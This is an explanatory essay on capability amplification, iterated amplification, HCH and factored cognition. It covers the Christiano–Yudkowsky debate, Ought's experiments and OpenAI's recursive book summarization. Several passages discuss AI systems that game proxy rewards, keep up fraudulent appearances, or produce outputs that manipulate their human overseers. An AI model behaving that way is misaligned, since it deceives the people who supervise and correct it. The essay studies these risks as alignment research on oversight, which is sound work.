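# What language-model task decomposition shows about capability amplification

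## What capability amplification is and how it was meant to work

Capability amplification is a way to build a more capable AI system from a weaker one. Many copies of the weaker system divide a task among themselves, usually directed by a person who combines their results. The group is slow and expensive, but the hope is that it can do things no single copy can. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want), set out the idea in 2016 as half of a plan. In the other half, developers train a fast model to copy the slow group, build the next group from copies of that model, and repeat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, objected in 2018 that such a group would either fail at hard intellectual work or lose the alignment of its members. At the time, no machine could answer open-ended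 questions well enough to be a member of such a group. Language models now can, and researchers have used them to divide up real tasks, such as summarizing a book.

### The missing training signal

Training a machine-learning system requires a way to score what it does. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by where that score can come from. A program can check who won a game of Go. No program can judge whether a car is driving well, but a person can demonstrate good driving or judge an attempt. Other tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, are "beyond human scale". A single person can't do them or take in enough of the situation to judge someone else's attempt. Developers could wait a few years to see how the economy fares, but a system learns very slowly from such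 late feedback.

Developers in this position usually substitute a measurable proxy, such as user satisfaction for long-term benefit to society. But a system that pushes hard on satisfaction ratings may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate the people who give them. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a summary of Christiano's scheme, explains that a system trained to imitate a human expert avoids much of this danger, but its ability stops near the expert's. Training a system to pursue a broad reward may make it far more capable than the expert, but its goal will be at best almost right. Cotra asks how anyone could build an AI that is both aligned and much more capable than the best humans if people only know how to align systems that narrowly copy human behaviour.

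### Amplifying a policy

Christiano suggested defining an improvement in behaviour instead of defining good behaviour outright. He uses "policy" to mean a mapping from inputs to outputs, which specifies what a system would do in response to anything it might receive. Amplification is a procedure that uses a weak policy A, typically many times, to implement a better policy A⁺. "Better" here ignores how much computation a policy uses. In Christiano's example, A runs in one second and A⁺ may take a day.

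In his own, smaller example, a person has twenty seconds and a question-answering system, A, to work out whether table salt or table sugar is more water-soluble. Asked directly, A answers that it does not know. The person then asks how to quantify water-solubility, and A replies that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. So the person asks how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, then how much sugar, and A answers 360 grams and two kilograms. The person reports that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt, and this report is the output of A⁺.

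This is an easy case because A already had both figures and only needed the person to split the comparison into two measurements. The person also understood the whole problem, so the example doesn't depend on any idea too large for one participant.

How far repeated amplification can go is a matter of what Christiano calls reachability. Fix a class of policies that are cheap to run, for instance all those that a neural network of ten layers can implement. A policy C is reachable from A if a chain of policies in this class leads from A to C, and each policy in the chain is no better than the amplification of the one before it. Ideally every policy in the class would be reachable from the emptiest possible start, a policy that never outputs anything. (To amplify that one, the person simply does the work unaided.)

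An obstruction divides the class of policies into a lower and an upper part, such that amplifying a policy in the lower part never brings it to the level of any policy in the upper part. Christiano constructs an artificial example to show that obstructions can exist. Suppose a person's brain holds a random function that maps any string of bits to a single bit, and the only way to learn its value is to feed the string to that person at one bit per second. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, nobody can query a string of N + 1 bits. Because the function is random, its values on shorter strings give no clue to its values on longer ones, so repeating the procedure doesn't help. Christiano was most interested in a less contrived obstruction, which is work that needs concepts slightly too complicated for any individual copy to understand.

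He also sketched several ways to organize the copies. In the simplest, one copy thinks about the question and writes a hint for a second copy, which answers. In a more complex version, a leader can create more copies and send them questions. If those copies can do the same, the questions form a tree. The most general version adds a large external memory that holds the task. The leader receives only the task's location. Copies can run programs over the memory and send one another pointers to parts of it, so no copy has to read all of it.

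The tree-shaped versions rest on a hypothesis called factored cognition, which holds that people or machines can break hard thinking into small, mostly independent pieces and do each piece with little knowledge of the rest. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a non-profit research organization that set out to test the hypothesis, introduces it with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question from a field of physics they have never heard of. They will probably run out of time before they have learned enough to answer. Suppose they can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that every answer comes back at once. Then suppose each copy has 100 assistants of its own. Two levels of this put 10,100 assistants behind the original question, and three levels put over a million. Ought wanted to know whether any number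 of assistants could answer the question when each has only 15 minutes to learn anything. Capability amplification itself does not depend on factored cognition. A person who works for a whole day with a few assistants, all of whom see the entire problem, is also an amplified system.

### The loop and its limit

Amplification on its own soon requires an impractically large group. If each person consults two members of the level below, the group grows from one person to three, then to seven, and after n rounds it has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 members. Developers therefore use distillation, training a single fast model to reproduce the slow group's behaviour, and they build the next group from that model. Alternating the two steps is called iterated amplification.

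Cotra illustrates the loop with a personal assistant. A human overseer, H, first trains a model, A[0], to do an assistant's work as H would do it, including emails and meeting schedules. (She assumes a much more powerful form of imitation learning than existed in 2018.) A[0] has no skill that H lacks, but it runs faster, and H can use many copies at once. H asks one copy when to hold the client's team meetings, gives another the lunch order and another the client's budget, and then makes the decisions using their answers. Cotra writes this arrangement as Amplify(H, A[0]), and its decisions are better than H's alone. Developers then train a new model, A[1], to produce quickly what the arrangement produces slowly. The same H then works with copies of A[1], and developers train A[2] on their joint output. In pseudocode, the scheme repeats one line: A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)).

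AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned in much the same way. Its neural network proposes moves, and a search procedure runs the network many times as it looks ahead. The search finds better moves than the network does alone. Training moves the network towards the search's choices, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. The rules of Go determine who has won, but iterated amplification has no such outside standard, a difference that Christiano and colleagues stress. What counts as a good answer is implicit in how the human splits questions and combines the replies, which involves value judgments as well as facts, so the model has to learn the goal and the skill at the same time.

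If the loop ran forever and every distillation were perfect, it would settle on what Christiano calls HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they had the machine. This amounts to an endless tree of copies of one person, each of whom can put questions to further copies. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH using an operator, Amp(M), which is the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Training pushes M towards Amp(M), and HCH is the fixed point, where M = Amp(M) and further amplification changes nothing. Training would reach that point only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time, so HCH is a theoretical construct.

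HCH is useful for argument because it lets people reason about amplification without reasoning about neural networks. If no arrangement of copies of a person could accomplish some task, then no amplification procedure built on that person will reach a policy that accomplishes it. Hubinger gives sudden insight as a possible example, since hard problems may require it and trees of people may be unable to reproduce it. Whether HCH would be aligned is a separate question, and Hubinger thinks the answer depends heavily on who the humans in the tree are and what policy they follow.

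The case for safety has the form of an induction. One shows that a property holds at the start and that every step preserves it, and concludes that it holds all the way up:

1. The first model, A[0], is aligned.
2. If A[n] is aligned, then the group Amplify(H, A[n]) is aligned.
3. If that group is aligned, then the model A[n+1] that developers distil from it is aligned.

The second premise is supposed to hold because each copy still acts as a human assistant would in each of its individual decisions. The third is supposed to hold because developers use only narrow training techniques, which introduce no new behaviour. Cotra says of both only that "we can hope", and she regards the properties as necessary but probably not sufficient. Christiano had no formal statement of the argument, and he warned that a small chance of failure might grow from round to round. Even so, in 2017 he thought there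 was a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%, that the basic strategy could eventually train state-of-the-art agents that were also benign.

Capability depends on a further assumption. In Cotra's version, a person above some threshold of general ability can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, given unlimited time, memory and assistants about as intelligent as themselves. Her version also assumes that at least some human experts are above this threshold. Both claims could be true even if the second or third premise is false.

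### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran the complete loop on five problems small enough for a computer to check. In each, a model X receives a set of facts and answers questions about them. X is a Transformer, the type of neural network also behind today's language models. The researchers replaced the human with a short algorithm, H, that could split each kind of question.

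In the first problem, a permutation σ shuffles 64 elements, and σᵏ(x) is the place where element x ends up after k shuffles. To find σ¹²(x), H asks X for σ⁶(x), calls the reply y, and asks X for σ⁶(y). The only information H can reliably look up is the result of a single shuffle, and the rest has to come from X. At first X answers at random, but H can work out two or three shuffles using look-ups alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H and X together can then work out four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. The system only ever splits questions one level at a time, because X has already learned to answer the smaller questions.

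Four processes ran side by side. In one, H split questions with X's help and the system recorded every decision that H made. In another, a second model, H′, learned to predict those decisions. H′ then stood in for H and, together with X, answered fresh questions in bulk, while X trained on the resulting pairs of questions and answers. Because of H′, the system had to call on H itself fairly seldom:

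| Task | How H splits a question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a permutation up to 63 times | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Evaluate a variable in a series of 64 assignments | Look up its definition, evaluate the two variables in it, combine them | 6,000 |
| Find which tree in a forest contains a given vertex | Find a vertex nearer the tree's label, then ask about that vertex | 20,000 |
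| Find the distance between two vertices of a directed graph | Find the first vertex on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

X learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with a model trained on correct answers by ordinary supervised learning. The supervised model needed tens of millions of correct examples. The loop used about twice as much computation per question because it had to generate its own training targets, each of which took 3 to 10 calls to X and H′. At each further level of splitting, the group was slightly less accurate than X was one level down, because a right answer depended on several right answers from X.

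The gap between tens of thousands and tens of millions is impressive, but the two figures measure different things. A call to H returns a step of an algorithm that the researchers already knew to be correct, whereas a supervised example is one bare answer. The experiment therefore shows that when someone already has a method for splitting problems, a model can learn a complex skill from it, with no outside reward and without the training becoming unstable. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more examples, and they said the results gave no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks. None of the five tasks involved natural language. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the work, described the idea as in its "very early stages" and the test problems as toys.

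The experiment also did not measure alignment. Every question had one correct answer and H had no values for X to inherit or lose, so the researchers could measure only accuracy. The design still matters for alignment because the finished X answers in a single pass, without the tree of subquestions used in training. X may therefore solve the task in a completely different way from H, with shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues considered this an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient. However, it also means that a person's approval of every step in the decomposition does not amount to approval of the steps X takes.

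For real tasks they had an argument but no data. Their example is the choice between two designs for a public transit system. Copies of X could estimate the costs, forecast how many people would use each design and search for risks. Each of these tasks splits further, and a human could then decide how much weight each consideration deserves. Human organizations regularly outperform individuals in this way, and copies of a model should be easier to organize than people. They can work one after another, and the group need only do a little better than one copy to give a useful training signal. The researchers add that there are no office politics to manage because training has made every copy care only about the problem it is given, but this assumes that the copies are aligned.

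## What Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about, and what could test it

Yudkowsky's first objection was that individually aligned copies might not stay aligned as a group. He wrote down his objections to Christiano's scheme in March 2018, and Christiano added replies between the paragraphs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the result. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the plan. His general complaint was that Christiano's answer to one difficulty tended to make another worse, and he could not see any single version of the scheme in which all the answers held at once.

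### A bureaucracy in which nobody sees the whole

Yudkowsky had pressed Christiano to say what the slow group would look like before distillation. Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass around other people's phone numbers, none of whom understands the entire task. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, so that the room gives sensible replies in Chinese. Yudkowsky holds that the whole room can understand Chinese although the man does not. If so, the man can't express his own taste when the room orders dinner, because he doesn't know that it is ordering dinner.

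Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of good intentions, which affect only what an agent understands. If good people operate the parts of a huge computation but none of them can tell what it is doing, they can't steer it towards good ends, even if they may break its rules when they think it right. Concluding that a group is aligned because its members are aligned therefore requires a further premise, and Yudkowsky did not know which one Christiano wanted to use.

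Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view, misalignment comes from processes inside a system that optimize for something nobody wants. He planned to build weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing one, and repeat. This claim is more modest than a general law about parts and wholes, and easier to defend. But somebody still has to recognize such a process when it appears, and the members of the group may not see enough to notice it.

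Yudkowsky gave an example of how unaligned optimization might appear. A very large group could end up searching for outputs that its own members approve of. If the search were much smarter than the members, he would expect it to find outputs that manipulate them, since people are not secure systems. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can implement unaligned optimization, and that amplification works only if there is a way to gain capability without it. He said, "I think this is a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work." He hoped they could find simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed, and then run the tests.

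### The Hessian-free challenge

Christiano had earlier asked for a specific task that his kind of system could never do. Yudkowsky suggested the task of inventing Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that was slightly out of date by 2018.

To train a network, developers adjust its parameters, often millions of numbers, so as to reduce its error. The gradient gives the slope of the error with respect to each parameter. Second derivatives describe how those slopes themselves change, and a method that uses them can choose better steps. The trouble is that the Hessian, the table of all the second derivatives, has n² entries for n parameters, or a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Hessian-free methods never write the table down. They need only the product of the Hessian H with a chosen direction v, and two gradients taken a small distance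 ε apart are enough to approximate it:

Hv ≈ [∇f(θ + εv) − ∇f(θ)] / ε

Here f is the error and θ stands for the current parameters. A series of such products gives the method its next step.

In Yudkowsky's challenge, each member of the group runs for at most one day in total. The members are clever but start out knowing only concrete arithmetic, and by evening they can understand algebra. He asked how such a group could arrive at Hessian-free optimization. A person without calculus can get some feeling for a second derivative by thinking about acceleration, but he chose this example because he could think of no everyday comparison that would let that person use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design. Even if one existed, someone without calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

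He also ruled out a loophole in which the members work through the steps of a Turing machine (an idealized general-purpose computer) running a more advanced AI, which then invents the method. This could work in principle, but the members would contribute about as much as an immortal dog trained to operate the machine, and we couldn't infer anything about the AI from the dog's good nature.

Christiano had posed a similar puzzle in 2016, about people who have never met calculus and have to write a textbook on relativity. He knew the problem was difficult, but he did not accept that it would defeat a well-organized group. He replied that the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to run the experiment, though not this exact one, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought groups could do things that looked even harder to him, but he wasn't sure what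 Yudkowsky would count as harder, and the exchange ended without a task that both men accepted as a fair test.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the group could get very far on its members' own judgment. In AlphaGo Zero, the rules of the game keep correcting the network. He imagined a different Go program, whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Developers might train a network to jump straight to the state the program reaches after 100 steps, run that network for another 200 steps, and so on. If the original program stops improving at some point, the developers only reach that point faster, because the training has no outside signal of which moves win. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he believed that people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each had little time.

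Yudkowsky replied that a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos could probably do nice things, but that the scheme offered much less. Its members had to work in one-day stretches because developers could never collect enough month-long examples to train on. As he understood it, the first members might also be less able than an average human. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for a day would ever invent fire.

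### Imitation and what it costs

Yudkowsky liked the imitation part of the plan. Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can train for this because they can easily check whether the cube is solved. They also want the program to do nothing else, such as switching the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that transmits mobile-phone signals, but no simple score rules out every unwanted behavior. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person avoids this problem because it has the same properties as the person.

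Yudkowsky worried that an inexact imitation of a human could be unsafe. If developers somehow knew that their model was Paul Christiano with five IQ points missing and no other difference, Yudkowsky would still mostly trust it. If they knew only that people couldn't tell it from a human, it could have any property that people can't detect. He also argued that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. Building a program that beats the old Go master Shuusaku is easier than building one that plays so much like him that a scholar can't tell them apart. An AI that passed as human under the strictest examination would probably have to be smarter than any human, so developers would need a powerful, untrusted AI before they could start on the scheme meant to make powerful AI safe.

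Christiano agreed with much of this, and said that he neither expected perfect imitation nor relied on it. He relied instead on "informed oversight" and what he called reliability. In informed oversight, a smarter agent with access to a weaker agent's internal workings inspects its actions for harmful side effects. Reliability involves finding the situations in which an agent is most likely to behave badly, or showing that it won't. With both, imperfect imitators could make many mistakes without becoming dangerous. Christiano considered both problems hard, and said that if either turned out to be impossible, he would largely be convinced that he was doomed. In his reply, the plan's safety also depends on its capability, because the smarter overseer has to come from amplification.

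Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the resources needed for a scheme that Christiano had once sketched for getting honest imitation out of untrusted AIs. Developers would train a million different predictors of human behaviour, hope that at least one was honest, and compare the predictions with what real people do. Running a million predictors takes a million times as much computation as running one, and Yudkowsky calculated that testing them would also take an enormous amount of human work. Suppose a dishonest predictor assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a message that would corrupt the group. That leaves less probability for the messages people really send, so each real observation multiplies the predictor's odds by 999,999/1,000,000. After a million observations, the odds against it have grown only by a factor of e, about 2.7. Reaching odds of roughly 1,000 to 1 takes seven million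 observations, and Yudkowsky doubled that figure because some of the million predictors would get lucky. Each observation is one person thinking for one day, so 14 million observations require about 38,000 years of work.

Christiano said this had always been only one possible approach, and that he had since become pessimistic about it. He guessed that a better method would need a small, fixed number of observations for each bad predictor. Yudkowsky could accept extra computing that slowed a project by around 20 to 1 compared with rival AI projects, whereas Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed".

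Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not produce an aligned, powerful AI unless its builders already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate but pointed out that most of them also apply to other approaches to alignment.

### Claims that a test could settle

"Decomposability" refers to more than one question in this exchange, and evidence on one can easily be mistaken for evidence on another. Here, a node is a person or model call that handles one piece of a divided task.

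| Claim | What would support it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposability: a group of limited nodes can solve tasks that no node could solve alone | Groups solve tasks on which every single node fails, and larger groups solve more of them | Groups do no better than their best member, or stop improving as they grow |
| Distributed understanding: a group can do work that rests on concepts no single node understands | Nodes that demonstrably lack a concept produce work that depends on it | Groups succeed only when at least one node already has the concept |
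| Preservation: if the nodes are aligned, so are the amplified system and the model distilled from it | Groups and their distilled models keep to the nodes' values on tasks that reward betraying them | Well-meaning nodes jointly produce something that each would reject if they understood it |
| Imitation: models can stand in for people safely without being perfect copies | Inexact imitators make errors, but the errors are harmless | Models that pass for human turn out to have hidden harmful behaviour |
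| Cost: the trained system can compete with less careful ones | The distilled model matches the slow group at roughly the price of an ordinary model | Rivals get the same ability for a small fraction of the computation |

Yudkowsky challenged the claim about distributed understanding. He did not deny the decomposability claim outright, and the Go programs already supported a version of it. Any group that does what the distributed understanding claim describes has also done what the decomposability claim describes, but the salt and sugar example showed that the reverse doesn't hold.

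On Yudkowsky's argument, a group limited to what its members understand will not do the hardest work. But once the group goes beyond their understanding, their alignment no longer covers everything it does. A successful Hessian-free experiment would therefore have refuted him on capability while producing the sort of system whose alignment he doubted. Christiano's answer is that the group's understanding could grow without any part of the group optimizing for something unwanted. Scoring answers for correctness can't show whether that has happened.

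Language models make the decomposability claim much easier to test than it was in 2018, but they are hard to use for testing distributed understanding. Their training data covers a large part of the internet and includes calculus many times over. If a thousand calls to a model derive an optimization method, each call receives only a small part of the problem, but the relevant concepts are available in every call. A fair version of Yudkowsky's challenge needs nodes that have never learned those concepts, and experimenters have to check that they haven't.

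### Programmers in relay

Ought, whose board Christiano had joined, had to use people as nodes because language models were not yet good enough. By July 2018, it had built two software prototypes for splitting up questions and had run only informal trials with single users (Ought 2018). It planned a test with about five people to see how much harder the work gets when each participant is truly isolated than when one person does the whole breakdown. Ought's chief executive, Andreas Stuhlmüller, explained that the early trials were small and used people who already knew the research.

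Ben Goldhaber, with help from Owain Evans and Ought, led a larger experiment with 103 volunteer programmers from September to November 2018. They worked on problems from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles need both a mathematical insight and a working program. One simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player spent ten minutes on a problem and left notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A new player then took over for ten minutes, and so on until a program produced an answer that the website accepted.

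The players started 40 problems and solved four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay used 48 hours of work, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so most problems received as much work as a solo programmer might need. The amount of work varied a lot between problems, though, since only 25 had chains of more than five people.

The failures are more informative than the score. The longest chain, on a problem about step numbers, had 41 players and made substantial progress, but one wrong line of code remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. After 13 attempts at another problem, the answer was off by one part in a hundred million. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same participant did much better on a problem about primes, where an earlier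 player had worked out that they needed a fast test for primes, which anyone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

Goldhaber and Evans concluded that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay than alone. They had made no rigorous comparison, and they thought practised teams might have done better. Goldhaber later added that he could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame. The experiment also differed from Christiano's proposal. Players worked one after another instead of in a tree, and each could read the original problem, so nobody had to work without context. Since the players could all program and one person could have solved the problems, the experiment did not test whether a group can use ideas that none of its members has. It does illustrate the overhead of working in relay, because adding people doesn't help once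 reading the notes takes the full ten minutes.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

In 2019 Ought stopped asking groups to produce answers and began asking them to check the work of experts. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who has to decide what a reviewer thinks of an album but may read at most 650 characters. Two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead, can read the whole review and propose different answers. The judge can ask follow-up questions. The experts reply to each one, and a different judge chooses between their replies in the same way. Checking answers is closer than producing them to what a human overseer would have to do with a system that knows more than they do.

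Ought (2020) reported the most detailed results, which come from a simpler version that used Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, using subclaims and supporting quotes, and a second expert chose quotes to rebut it. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the claim counted as true only if every step passed.

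Each argument had three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw its quotes and rebuttals. At depth 2, the argument had subclaims, and some judges checked whether the quotes supported a subclaim while others checked whether the subclaims supported the main claim. The researchers analysed 2,722 judgments of 49 arguments, 25 of which were for false claims.

| Depth | Claims accepted | Of these, really true | Share of true claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
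|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 8% | 55% |
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 42% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time, so 69% is a modest success. The figure is also inflated, because the researchers chose the settings for combining judgments after seeing the data. At depth 2, the best setting took roughly the most sceptical judge's estimate for each step and passed the step if that estimate was above 23%. With the median judge's estimate and a 75% threshold, accuracy dropped to 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and were, on the whole, too credulous.

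The comparison between depth 1 and depth 2 is the relevant test of the decomposability claim, because it could show that dividing the evaluation helps. A depth-1 argument has only one step, so its judges see all of it, and the gain from depth 0 to depth 1 shows only that evidence helps. The gain from depth 1 to depth 2 was four percentage points on about 50 arguments, and Ought acknowledged that the results don't show whether the two depths really differ.

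Some of the mistakes look like small cases of what Yudkowsky described. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the quotes, which included "rich kids" and "brats", were consistent with it. A reader of the whole review would know that the group were immature adults, but the signs were scattered over about 5,000 characters of text, and no 200-character quote could convey them. In another case, the subclaims established that a reviewer was pleased to see a banned film spread and that the film made political statements, but not that the reviewer was pleased that the political statements were spreading. The reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the gap, and the second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotes, and no quote can show that something is missing.

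With middling settings, nine false claims got through, and in eight of these cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. The judges were trying to be accurate, but as a group they still endorsed false claims because someone had built arguments to support them, not because any judge had a hidden aim. True claims failed too, in six cases because the evidence was indirect. For example, a paragraph can imply that a film is good without stating it. Larger trees or rebuttals in the expert's own words might help with indirect evidence, but the researchers had not yet tried either.

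Evans (2020), in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, presented the work as a way to learn whether amplification and related schemes are viable. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in alignment debates, later commented on the post that the results did not seem very conclusive, and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had planned. Ought gave a partial answer in 2022, explaining that choosing a good task had turned out to be about as hard as designing a good procedure. When an experiment failed, the researchers could not tell whether the task or the procedure was at fault, and their findings seemed to depend heavily on the task. By then Ought had turned to building a research assistant out of language models.

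### Whether companies are a fair comparison

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought the outcome could have been predicted without these experiments. In a deliberately one-sided 2022 essay, he compared HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, to an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that real bureaucracies work badly because coordination is scarce, even though most of the people in them are decent and trying to help. He recalled asking Christiano in 2019 what the fallback plan was for when Ought's experiments failed. Christiano answered, in effect, that he would return to more foundational research, and Wentworth noted that by 2022 he had.

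A former engineer who replied to the essay explained why intellectual work is hard to divide. Ten people can design a better device than one person, but in his experience they have to talk constantly, until each understands much of what the others are doing. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and sometimes a hardware problem disappears when somebody realizes that the team misunderstood what the customer needs. Someone given only the laser problem would find neither solution. He expected the project to collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time.

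Another reader objected that companies obviously achieve things that individuals can't. Wentworth agreed, and named assembly lines and competitive markets as cases where division works well. But he thought a company may succeed because a few members each do a very large piece of the thinking, which factored cognition rules out. He also thought that examples of success could not settle the matter, because a plan to solve alignment by dividing it up has to divide every subproblem, and every subproblem of those. The plan fails if there is a single subproblem that people can't divide without losing some crucial consideration.

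I think that is a good argument against relying on factored cognition for everything, but a much weaker one against the decomposability claim, which concerns only what some groups can do. In iterated amplification, the nodes also improve from round to round, so a single node may be able to handle a piece in a later round that can't be divided in this one. But this helps only if the rounds in between keep producing better nodes without needing that piece, and nobody has shown that they would.

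Wentworth also argued that because each node has to choose which messages to forward up the tree, persuasive ones travel further whether or not they are correct. Suppose a node far down ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by a gripping argument. If the argument is persuasive enough, the nodes above pass it on. In an exponentially large tree, the top may receive the message most likely to be forwarded out of an enormous number. This can happen without anyone having bad intentions, so it threatens the preservation claim as well as accuracy. Wentworth was less sure that it would ruin a group of people who were watching for it, and he would have been more optimistic if the nodes could check their ideas by experiment.

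Wei Dai, whose separate objection to the scheme concerns corrigibility (an AI's readiness to accept correction), doubted that bureaucracies were good evidence here. Economists' standard explanations of waste in firms and markets depend on people having different interests. If everyone wanted the same thing, most of those inefficiencies would disappear from the models, and it would be hard to explain why large firms exist at all. Copies of one person share aims much more closely than employees do, and HCH has an unlimited supply of free labour. He asked why shared aims and free labour would not be enough.

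Wentworth answered that people with shared aims still have to find out who knows what and which work is worth doing. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Wei Dai replied that communication that takes a lot of work need not matter much when labour is free. Neither had data from a group of real copies, and such data can't come from human institutions.

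Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, added that one model can fill every role in the group. Developers could work out an elaborate cooperation procedure once and every node would know it, whereas a human organization has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if so much depended on it, people ought to be testing such procedures already. He was less persuaded by the argument that a tree might be vastly larger than any human organization, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

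Shah had also predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played it. He expected one hard problem to take more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone, or over 1,500 people with ten minutes each. Defenders of factored cognition say that nobody expected a small group to solve the hardest tasks without further tricks, such as storing and reusing answers or letting software do some of the splitting. Ought's thought experiment gave a person 10,100 assistants after two levels, whereas the longest relay had 41 players. On this view, Ought chose hard tasks because success would have been so valuable, and failure is only weak evidence about larger groups. That defence is reasonable, but it also means that human experiments of an affordable size could never have provided strong evidence against the decomposability claim. The obvious remedy was to replace people with something cheaper,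 and Ought had tried this by late 2019. Its system used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to split complicated questions into simpler ones, then looked up the answers with Google and combined them. It got about 30% of the questions right.

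## Summarizing whole books by summarizing summaries

In 2021 a team at OpenAI, managed by Christiano and Jan Leike, divided a much longer task among calls to a much stronger model than GPT-2. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters, to summarize entire novels. OpenAI's announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), presents the work as research on overseeing models whose output takes people too long to judge. A book summary is a convenient example because nobody can judge one properly without spending many hours on the book.

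### A tree of summaries

GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, while a novel of 100,000 words has at least 130,000 tokens. A program therefore cut each book into chunks of about 600 tokens, preferably at chapter ends or other natural breaks, and the model summarized each chunk in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries into a new text, which the same model summarized. At higher levels, the program joined up to eight summaries at a time, until a single summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 chunks, 20 summaries on the next level and a few on the level above that.

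The researchers aimed to shorten the text five- to tenfold at each level. At a steady factor of seven, a novel of 100,000 words becomes about 14,300 words of chunk summaries, then 2,040 words, then 290, or about three words for every thousand in the book. Real trees usually had one more level because the last step compresses less. A detail reaches the final summary only if it is selected again at every level.

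A chunk from the middle of a novel may make little sense to someone who hasn't read the beginning, so the model also received the summaries of earlier chunks, as many as would fit. When it summarized pages 5 and 6, for example, its input also included the end of its summaries of pages 1 to 4. At higher levels, it received earlier summaries from the same level. Supplying the earlier text itself worked less well because so little of it fitted. In both versions the context came only from earlier in the book, so no call included information about what would happen later.

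### What the labelers judged

The model first learned to imitate summaries written by labelers, whom OpenAI trained and paid by the hour. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and learns from a score. Labelers compared two summaries of the same text, a separate reward model learned to predict their choices, and the summarizer learned to write what the reward model scored highly. A penalty kept the summarizer close to the version trained by imitation. Even so, it picked up odd habits, and at one point it strongly favoured summaries that opened with somebody "reflecting". Training treated each summary as a separate task, so the model got no extra reward when its summary of one chunk improved the final summary.

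Labelers took about a third as long to compare summaries as to write them, partly because they could make several comparisons after reading a text once. Once the model had learned the basics, comparisons also improved it more than additional written summaries did. In a test on chunk summaries with a smaller model, 10,000 written summaries plus 10,000 comparisons gave clearly better results than 20,000 written summaries.

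Above the lowest level, labelers read text that the model had written. This part of the study most resembles amplification, since the model does most of the reading and the person supplies the judgment. But labelers had to judge each summary only against its direct input, so their judgments did not show whether it was faithful to the book. Suppose a chunk summary says that a character died when he had only fainted. At the next level, a summary that repeats the death counts as accurate, and one that leaves it out may lose marks for omitting something important. During training, nobody compared the final summary with the book.

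Wu and colleagues would have preferred to judge every summary against the pages it covered, with the lower summaries as an aid, so that labelers could go back to the book when their input was confusing or contradictory. They instead judged each summary only against its input, because the original text would not fit in the model's context window and because going back to the book would have complicated their software and made the labelers' work harder.

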